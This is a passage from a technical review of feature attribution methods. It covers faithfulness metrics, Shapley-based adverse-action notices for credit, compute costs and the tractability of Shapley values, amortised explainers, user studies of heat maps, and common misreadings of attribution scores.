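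Shanklin and colleagues describe every such test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form. In their view, the metrics test different claims rather than imperfectly measuring one quantity. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true, but a list of scores can be read as more than one claim. One reader may take it to mean that the output depends on the top features, another that the top features are enough to produce it, and a third that the scores predict the effect of each change. The tester has to choose one of these claims and justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

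The four-feature example supports this explanation well, because the conflict remains even though the function is fully known. The explanation fits the results of Picard and colleagues less well. Two testers may both want to know what happens when the evidence in a patch disappears, yet get different rankings because one replaced the patch with grey and the other with noise. That looks more like a measurement problem, though Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can be either a measurement problem or a difference in the question being asked.

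### Reasons for refusing credit

Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the principal reasons for the decision, and under the official interpretation of the rules these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce such notices for machine-learning models. They group related features into factors and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. They then use Shapley values to split the gap between the two scores among the factors, and name the factors with the largest shares.

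The lending setting favours a reference applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

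Interactions are harder to treat. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly between the short history and the high use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit-use figure was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

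Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measured here in log-odds, prefer different notices:

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| high credit use, late payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| short history, high credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The Shapley notice is the best of the three on sufficiency. The notice that names high credit use and late payments is the best on comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would help the applicant most. Occlusion would name the short history and the high credit use, which have the largest individual effects, but correcting both helps no more than correcting one.

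Since a notice is supposed to help people improve or correct their applications, comprehensiveness seems the better test here. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a general rule, with good reason. If the lender applied a penalty when either of two factors was bad, a ranking by individual effects would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, as with the capped sum at (1, 1). They conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why the largest shares of the score should determine what applicants learn.

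The grouping step in Nair and colleagues' procedure partly solves this problem. If the lender treated the short history and the high credit use as a single factor, that factor would receive the full 4 and rank first. The lender could then tell the applicant in the notice that the two counted only in combination, which separate scores cannot show.

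## Cost and access to the model

Attribution methods differ by many orders of magnitude in the compute they need, which matters to users who need many attributions, such as a lender that has to explain every refusal. Nearly all of the compute goes to running the model, so it is natural to measure it in passes. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass sends gradients or relevance from the output back to the input. In most networks, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

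### Counting passes

The table gives the number of passes needed to explain one output value, first for d features and then for a 1,000-token prompt with each token as a feature.

| Method | Passes for d features | Passes for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | 1 forward, 1 modified backward |
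| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 50 forward, 50 backward (m = 50) |
| Occlusion | d + 1 forward | 1,001 forward |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, N altered copies | N forward | 5,000 forward (N = 5,000) |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ forward | about 10³⁰¹ forward |

DeepLIFT costs one forward pass more than a gradient, because it also runs the network on the reference.

A longer prompt makes each pass slower as well. The attention layers compare every token with every other, so their work grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* makes this point about methods that replace a model's internal components one at a time, and it also applies to deleting tokens. Doubling the prompt doubles the number of deletions and quadruples the attention work in each, so the total attention work grows eightfold, compared with fourfold for a gradient. Since the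 deletions don't depend on one another, a machine with enough memory can run many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

The ranking of methods by computation changes when the output is a long text. Wu and colleagues count the passes for a prompt of N words and a response of M words. Occlusion, which masks one prompt word at a time, takes about N forward passes, because a single pass over the prompt and the fixed response gives the probability of every response word. Gradient times input takes one forward pass but M backward passes, one per response word, and integrated gradients multiplies both numbers by the number of steps. With 1,000 prompt words, 200 response words and 50 steps, occlusion needs 1,000 forward passes, gradient times input needs 1 forward and 200 backward passes, and integrated gradients needs 50 forward and 10,000 backward passes. Integrated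 gradients needs much less computation than occlusion for a single output, but more in this example.

The factor M is avoidable if one score per prompt word is enough. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass from the total log-probability of the response gives the same scores as adding up the M separate results. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, computes gradient times input this way, with one forward and one backward pass per answer. Finding which prompt words led to which response words still requires all M passes.

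### Measured speeds

Samek and colleagues timed three methods on two image networks in 2020, in explanations per second on one graphics processor (GPU):

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 204.1 | 188.7 |

Current hardware is faster, but the ratios between running times are still informative because they follow roughly from the number of passes each method needs. Occlusion moved a 32 by 32 pixel patch across a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps of 16 pixels, which gives 169 positions, each requiring a forward pass. Relevance propagation took about as long as three forward passes, so it should be about 56 times faster than occlusion. It was 85 times faster on VGG-16 and 47 times faster on ResNet-50. The smoothed integrated gradients used 25 evaluations, five steps from each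 of five starting points.

Occlusion is much slower at finer resolutions. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would require 37,249 positions and increase the time for a VGG-16 explanation from 0.4 seconds to about a minute and a half.

For language models, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the average time to explain the classification of one film review. They used a single GPU with 48 GB of memory:

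| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (seconds) | Mistral-7B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Value zeroing and ReAGent are perturbation methods. Value zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, and ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second language model. The models answered with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", so these times are for the kind of output that takes the least compute.

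Integrated gradients took about ten times as long as gradient times input, with almost no improvement in Huang and Chan's tests. They scored both methods with variants of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that keep or remove words at random, with probabilities based on the attribution. Averaged over five datasets, the two methods differed by at most 0.014 on either measure for either model. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that integrated gradients produced poor maps on language models and needed about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own single-pass method.

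### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

The direct way to compute exact Shapley values is to run the model on all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, but a better algorithm might avoid this. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed when this is possible. They proved that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

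Completeness means that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output, so anyone who can compute the scores quickly can also get the average quickly by subtracting the sum of the scores from f(x).

The other direction uses the fact that a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. Suppose there are n features, each either on or off, and all are on in the input to explain. Let vₖ be the total of the expected outputs over all subsets of k features known to be on. Now raise each feature's probability p of being on to (p + z)/(1 + z), and write E_z[f] for the new average output. Then

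v₀ + v₁z + ... + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z[f].

The averages for n + 1 values of z therefore determine all the totals, with no need to list the subsets. For the capped sum at (1, 0.5), with each feature on half the time, the totals are 0.625, 1.75 and 1. Setting z = 1 raises the probabilities to 0.75 and the average output to 0.84375. Four times this average is 3.375, the sum of the three totals. Scoring a feature requires computing such totals for the other features twice, once with that feature on and once with it off.

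The problem is therefore easy for models whose average output is easy to compute. A linear model's average output is its output at the average input. For a decision tree, we multiply each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and add up the results. If a model sums or averages the outputs of several trees, we combine the trees' scores in the same way.

Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, is one of the hard cases. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its average output is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known fast algorithm. The same holds for neural networks with S-shaped units. For logistic regression, an analyst can avoid this problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds are just the weighted sum, so the analyst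 can read off the exact scores as for any linear model.

The result for trees depends on the assumption that features are independent. When features are dependent, computing conditional Shapley values can be hard even for a model that outputs one of its features. The computation is also #P-hard when the distribution is a table of training data, even though averaging the model's output over the table takes one run per row.

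TreeSHAP is fast because it does not compute these conditional values exactly. In the earlier example, where x2 is a copy of x1 and the model uses only x1, TreeSHAP follows both branches whenever x1 is absent, even if x2 is present and x1's value is therefore known. So it returns the interventional scores rather than the conditional ones in the original definition of SHAP.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on how they are defined. For some tree ensembles, including those built with the XGBoost software, interventional scores take polynomial time, while conditional scores are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them would also solve many famous problems considered intractable. For neural networks, even the simplest version, which uses a single reference input, is computationally hard.

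Ensembles that average their trees' outputs take less computation to explain than ensembles in which each tree casts a vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an algorithm that computes exact values for a voting ensemble by going through every combination of one path from each tree. Ten trees with 100 leaves each have up to 10²⁰ such combinations, whereas explaining an average of the same trees requires processing only 1,000 leaves.

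These theorems describe how the computation needed for exact scores grows in the worst case. A table with 12 features has 4,096 feature subsets, which a fast model can process in seconds. For larger inputs, sampling estimators need far fewer model runs but lose some accuracy.

### Amortised explainers

Amortised explainers avoid starting afresh with each input by training a second network to predict attributions in a single forward pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, did this for Shapley values. The obvious approach would be to compute Shapley values for many examples and train a network to reproduce them, but that would be very expensive. FastSHAP instead trains the explainer g directly on the regression behind KernelSHAP, by minimising

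E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ gᵢ(x) )² ], with the sum over the features in S,

where x is a random training input, S a random subset drawn with the Shapley weights, and v(S) the output with only those features present. Each training step needs the model's output for only a few subsets, and the explainer learns from many inputs at once.

The predicted scores might not sum to the right total. According to *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), FastSHAP either penalises the gap during training or corrects the predictions by spreading the gap equally over the features. If the explainer predicts (0.7, 0.2) for the capped sum, the gap is 0.1 and the corrected scores, (0.75, 0.25), are exact. But a prediction of (0.45, 0.45) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which also sums to 1 but is wrong. With integrated gradients, an analyst can see from a wrong total that more steps are needed, but FastSHAP's correction removes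 this sign of error.

In experiments on tables and images, Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP produced each explanation orders of magnitude faster than existing estimators. That comparison leaves out training the explainer, which takes most of the computation. Suppose training takes 10 million runs of the original model and KernelSHAP would take 2,000 runs per input. FastSHAP then saves computation only after 5,000 explanations. A bank may need that many in a week, but a researcher with 50 puzzling cases would use less computation with KernelSHAP. Fucci and colleagues point out that each model needs its own explainer, so a company that updates its model every month would have to repeat the training every month.

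A learned explainer saves queries but can make mistakes of its own. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that learned explainers often generalise badly to inputs unlike their training data. Those are often the inputs that people most want explained. One can check an individual attribution by removing a few random sets of features and comparing the changes in output with the scores, but this uses some of the queries that the explainer was meant to save.

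### What each kind of access allows

Someone who uses a model through a paid interface can only submit inputs and read outputs, so they can use occlusion, RISE, LIME and the sampling versions of Shapley values, but not gradients, integrated gradients or decomposition. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that occlusion works without access to gradients.

Deleting each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,000 queries and about a million input tokens, which costs $2 per explanation at $2 per million tokens. Scoring 50 sentences instead takes 50 queries and costs about 10 cents. The attribution is coarser, but a reader may prefer sentences anyway. ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences, can work with 32 queries.

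For generated text, occlusion also requires the probability the model assigns to a fixed response. If the interface returns only text, the analyst can submit each altered prompt many times and count how often the answer changes. Twenty repetitions would raise the cost from $2 to $40 and still give only a rough estimate.

With open weights, every family of methods can be used in principle, and memory is usually the limit. Huang and Chan explained a model with 70 billion parameters on a single 80 GB GPU by storing each weight in 4 bits. The attributions then describe the compressed model, which may differ slightly from the original. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and took 0.32 seconds per review on the Llama model, but they acknowledge that it can't be used on proprietary models.

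Explaining a model that is not differentiable requires queries or a method designed for the model's structure, even when the analyst has full access. For example, a decision tree might output 0 for incomes below 30,000 and 1 for incomes above. If the reference income is below 30,000 and the actual income is above, the output rises by 1, and occlusion gives income the full 1. Integrated gradients gives it 0, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. For trees, TreeSHAP is faster than sampling and has no sampling error, but the analyst must be able to read the splits.

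A system can be non-differentiable even when its parts are differentiable. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step selects a few documents and discards the rest. Gradients can show how the language model used the selected documents, but they can't be traced back through the selection. To find out which words in the question led the search to select the wrong document, one has to change the words and run the search again.

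### Engineering effort

Counting passes through the model leaves out the time it takes to write the code. Occlusion needs only a loop that calls the model. Gradients are almost as easy, because standard neural network software computes them automatically. Relevance propagation needs a rule for each type of layer, and Samek and colleagues' implementation assumes the network is, or can be converted into, a standard sequence of layers. Wu and colleagues note that even language models built on the same transformer design differ in how they encode word positions and in their feed-forward layers, so rules written for one may not fit another.

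Samek and colleagues argue that the speed of relevance propagation makes up for this effort, and for large jobs it can. At the speeds they measured for VGG-16, explaining a million images takes 82 minutes with relevance propagation, two days with integrated gradients and almost five days with occlusion. If the rules already exist, relevance propagation is clearly the fastest choice. But if an engineer needs a week to write and test them, occlusion would finish the million images sooner, and it would explain a few hundred in minutes.

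Testing the rules is the harder part, because a program with a wrong rule usually still runs and returns a plausible map. Checking that relevance sums to the same total in every layer catches some mistakes, but it misses a rule that conserves the total and assigns relevance to the wrong units.

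## What people can read from the scores

Readers usually see image attributions as heat maps, which look quite different between families of methods. Samek and colleagues compared three methods on photographs of, for example, a lighthouse and a snowmobile. Occlusion marks coarse regions and doesn't show which details in them mattered. Integrated gradients colours individual pixels, marking many as evidence for the class and many as evidence against it. LRP also preserves fine structure, but gives fewer negative scores and tends to mark whole parts of an object.

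A surrogate usually gives a short list of features with weights. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) limited LIME to five words per film review. For "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", the main positive words were "funny" and "moment", and "sucks" had a weight of −0.23.

Samek and colleagues also saved the maps as JPEG files and used the average size in bytes as a rough measure of how much information a reader faces:

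| Network | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |

By file size, occlusion maps are the easiest to read, and integrated gradients maps are about eight times as complex. But the occlusion files are small partly because the patch was large, and a smaller patch would produce larger files. File size also ignores meaning. A blank map would have the smallest file, and a reader may understand a detailed outline of a dog faster than a vague blob. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, although they find that the formulas in use all measure some kind of size.

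### Experiments with readers

Researchers once judged maps mainly by whether they highlighted what people would look at. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that this can lead to confirmation bias, because a network may rely on something other than the object people expect. The experiments below instead measure what people can do with an explanation.

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they predicted the output for an altered version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model was right and wrong equally often, so participants couldn't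 succeed by guessing the true label.

When the model predicted people's incomes from a table, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71 per cent, with a margin of error of 9 points. On film reviews the gain was 1 point, well within the margin of error. Anchors had no clear effect on either task. The study compared ten combinations of method and dataset, so the single clear gain, with a p-value of 0.014, is modest evidence. The study could also have missed real benefits because the margins of error were wide. Participants gave LIME the highest average rating on both tasks, but their ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly.

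Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person studied 15 images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. After every five images, they predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps, so that a map could not give the answer away. In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, with an asterisk where the improvement was statistically significant:

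| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Coarse maps worked well for the huskies and wolves, where people only had to notice that the network was using the background. By the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw no maps. Maps with smaller JPEG files tended to be more useful on this task, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Scores on the deletion test of faithfulness did not predict usefulness.

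No method helped with the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which regions affected the network's output but not which features of those regions did so. Both foxes have ears, and highlighting an ear doesn't show whether its width or its point mattered. The researchers also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This supports their explanation, which is plausible but rests on only three tasks.

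In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. All saw the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The images included adversarial examples and many hard cases. On everyday objects, people were right 72.4 per cent of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 76.1 per cent with the three most similar training images from the predicted class. On dog breeds, Grad-CAM made no significant difference, but accuracy fell from 61.7 per cent to 56.7 per cent with extremal perturbation (a successor to meaningful perturbation) and to 57.2 per cent with the similar images.

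One group saw maps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and has no access to the classifier, and did about as well as the Grad-CAM group on both tasks. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heat maps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right, and a map that does this can still be faithful. Results were better on ordinary photographs of everyday objects, where accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, rose from 84.8 per cent with the confidence alone to as much as 88.8 per cent with heat maps. The study has no results for plain gradients, integrated gradients or SHAP, which Nguyen and colleagues dropped because the maps were too noisy to be useful in a pilot.

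### Finding a flaw nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether people can use attributions for a harder task, which is to find a cue that a model should not rely on. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue, and only one group of participants knew that such cues were possible.

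Without explanations, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about possible cues, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures a model's dependence on concepts the user defines in advance.

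The maps themselves were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that marks only a planted text tag, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 for a dog classifier that relied on the tag and 0.77 for one that did not, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

An image without the tag cannot reveal the problem either, because it contains nothing to highlight. Attribution maps revealed the copyright watermark in PASCAL VOC only because the horse pictures contained it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, with inputs that contain the cue and the class it points to. The maps were unreliable for a blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)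 is more hopeful, stating that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and the paper proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task.

These studies used image networks and small classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read scores for long prompts. More recent work on predicting models' behaviour includes explanations that language models write themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Limpijankit and colleagues that explanations of generated text helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. It also warns that language models standing in for human participants can bypass the explanations. A model that can work out the answer from the input alone will score well even with a useless explanation, so its success doesn't show that people would benefit.

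### "Changing this feature would change the outcome"

People can use an occlusion score to tell how the output changes only for the one replacement it tests, with the other features unchanged. They can use a gradient this way only for changes small enough that the slope stays about the same. A surrogate's coefficient averages a feature's effect over altered copies of the input, so it is a good guide only if that effect is similar in all of them.

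Integrated gradients, Shapley values and decompositions divide an output among the features, and a feature's share may differ from the effect of changing that feature. On the capped sum at (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives the second feature 1/3, but removing that feature leaves the output at 1. The shares do match in an additive model, where each feature's effect is independent of the others, if the method is complete, gives each feature its own effect, and uses the same reference as the change in question. For other changes, such as a slightly higher income, the impossibility theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear.

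A feature may also change the score without changing the decision. If a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, a feature that raises one applicant's score from 0.7 to 0.9 does not affect the approval.

The effect of changing a word also depends on what replaces it. Hase and Bansal give the example of "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. The five words in LIME's explanation all had weights below 0.04 in magnitude, and the intercept was 0.91, so the surrogate predicted a positive review even with all five deleted. Replacing three of them, to give "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", changed the model's prediction to negative. LIME's weights estimate the effect of deleting a word, not of replacing it with another word such as "devoid".

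How much false positives matter depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because changing a listed feature should change the decision. A scientist studying protein interactions may prefer a few false positives to a missed discovery, because expert knowledge can weed out the false positives.

### "This feature is related to the outcome in the world"

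A model can use a feature that has no relation to the outcome. The standard example is a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model only by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and Wilming have used this example in their work on explanation methods.

Suppose a laboratory measures a hormone with a machine whose readings drift. The first feature is the patient's reading, x1 = hormone + drift. The second is a reading from a blank sample, x2 = drift. Drift is independent of the hormone, so x2 alone carries no information about the patient. The best model is nevertheless

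f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2,

which recovers the hormone exactly.

Suppose the hormone level is 3 and the drift is 2, with all quantities measured as deviations from their averages. The input is then (5, 2) and the output is 3. With a reference of zero, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and interventional Shapley values all give (5, −2). The plain gradient gives (1, −1). These scores correctly describe the model, which subtracts the second reading. But a doctor who took the −2 as a medical finding would look for a connection between the blank sample and the patient's hormone level that doesn't exist.

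Conditional Shapley values, which take the relationships in the data into account, still give credit to the blank sample. If the hormone and the drift follow normal distributions with equal variance, the expected output is 2.5 when only x1 = 5 is known and 0 when only x2 = 2 is known. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, the blank sample.

The change in the expected output when one knows only x2, E[f(X) | x2] − E[f(X)], does give zero. It reflects an association in the world if the model predicts the outcome well and the analyst has estimated the conditional distribution correctly, but even then it does not show that the feature causes the outcome. None of the four families justifies this reading from its scores alone. Nor does a zero score show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, since a copied feature that the model ignores gets an interventional score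 of zero even though it predicts the outcome well.

### "A low score means the model ignores it"

Most methods give a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, but they can also give zero to a feature the model uses. Occlusion can do this when another feature compensates for its removal, gradients when the output is locally flat, Shapley values when the feature's effects cancel, and LIME when the explanation lists too few features to include it.

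If adding a feature never lowers the output, whichever other features are present, then an exact Shapley value of zero means that adding it to any subset of the other features makes no difference for this input and reference. The Shapley value is an average of these changes in output, and since none of them is negative, the average can be zero only if they are all zero. The feature may still matter for another input.

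The same assumption doesn't help with integrated gradients. The function min(x1, x2) never falls when either feature rises. At (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the second feature a score of zero, even though removing that feature would lower the output from 1 to 0.

A score that is low but not zero needs even more care, because many small scores can add up. A thousand pixels that each score 0.001 contribute 1 in total, but they would all look blank on a map whose colours run up to 0.1.

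### Words, regions and concepts

Grouping features makes attributions shorter and easier to understand. Analysts add up the scores of word fragments to get a score for the word, or the scores of pixels to get a score for a region. Adding scores preserves completeness but hides conflicting evidence within a group. A region with scores of 3 and −3 has a total of zero, the same as a region the model does not use.

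Adding the scores of a group's features can give a different result from treating the group as a single feature from the start. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding the first two gives their phrase 2/3. If the analyst treats that phrase as one feature, only two features remain, and each gets 1/2. Both calculations are valid, so the analyst should state which one produced the score.

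Grouping scores by concept is an attempt to show which patterns the network detected, as well as where they were in the image. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) run the backward pass of LRP but, at a chosen layer, let relevance continue through only one channel (a set of units that detect the same pattern). This produces a separate map and total score for each channel. To show what a channel detects, they display the images in which it received the most relevance. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted the head. The separate maps showed that the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature.

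Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on non-experts, 25 for each type of explanation, who had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced the prediction. With concept explanations, participants recognised the influence in 89 per cent of the cases where it was present and correctly ruled it out in 73 per cent of the cases where it was absent. The figures were 75 and 53 per cent for Grad-CAM, and 54 and 50 per cent for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. The participants who saw integrated gradients were nevertheless the most confident and rated its maps among the clearest. Concept explanations got the lowest rating for clarity. Everyone knew to look for the border, so the experiment does not show that concepts help people find unknown flaws.

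Concept explanations also depend on people naming the channels, and a convenient name can hide a distinction that the network makes. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons. Two of them detected round buttons and counted as evidence for "remote control" and against "laptop". A third, which detected keyboard keys, did the reverse. Merging the four into a single "button" concept would simplify the explanation, but it would no longer show how the network tells the two devices apart.
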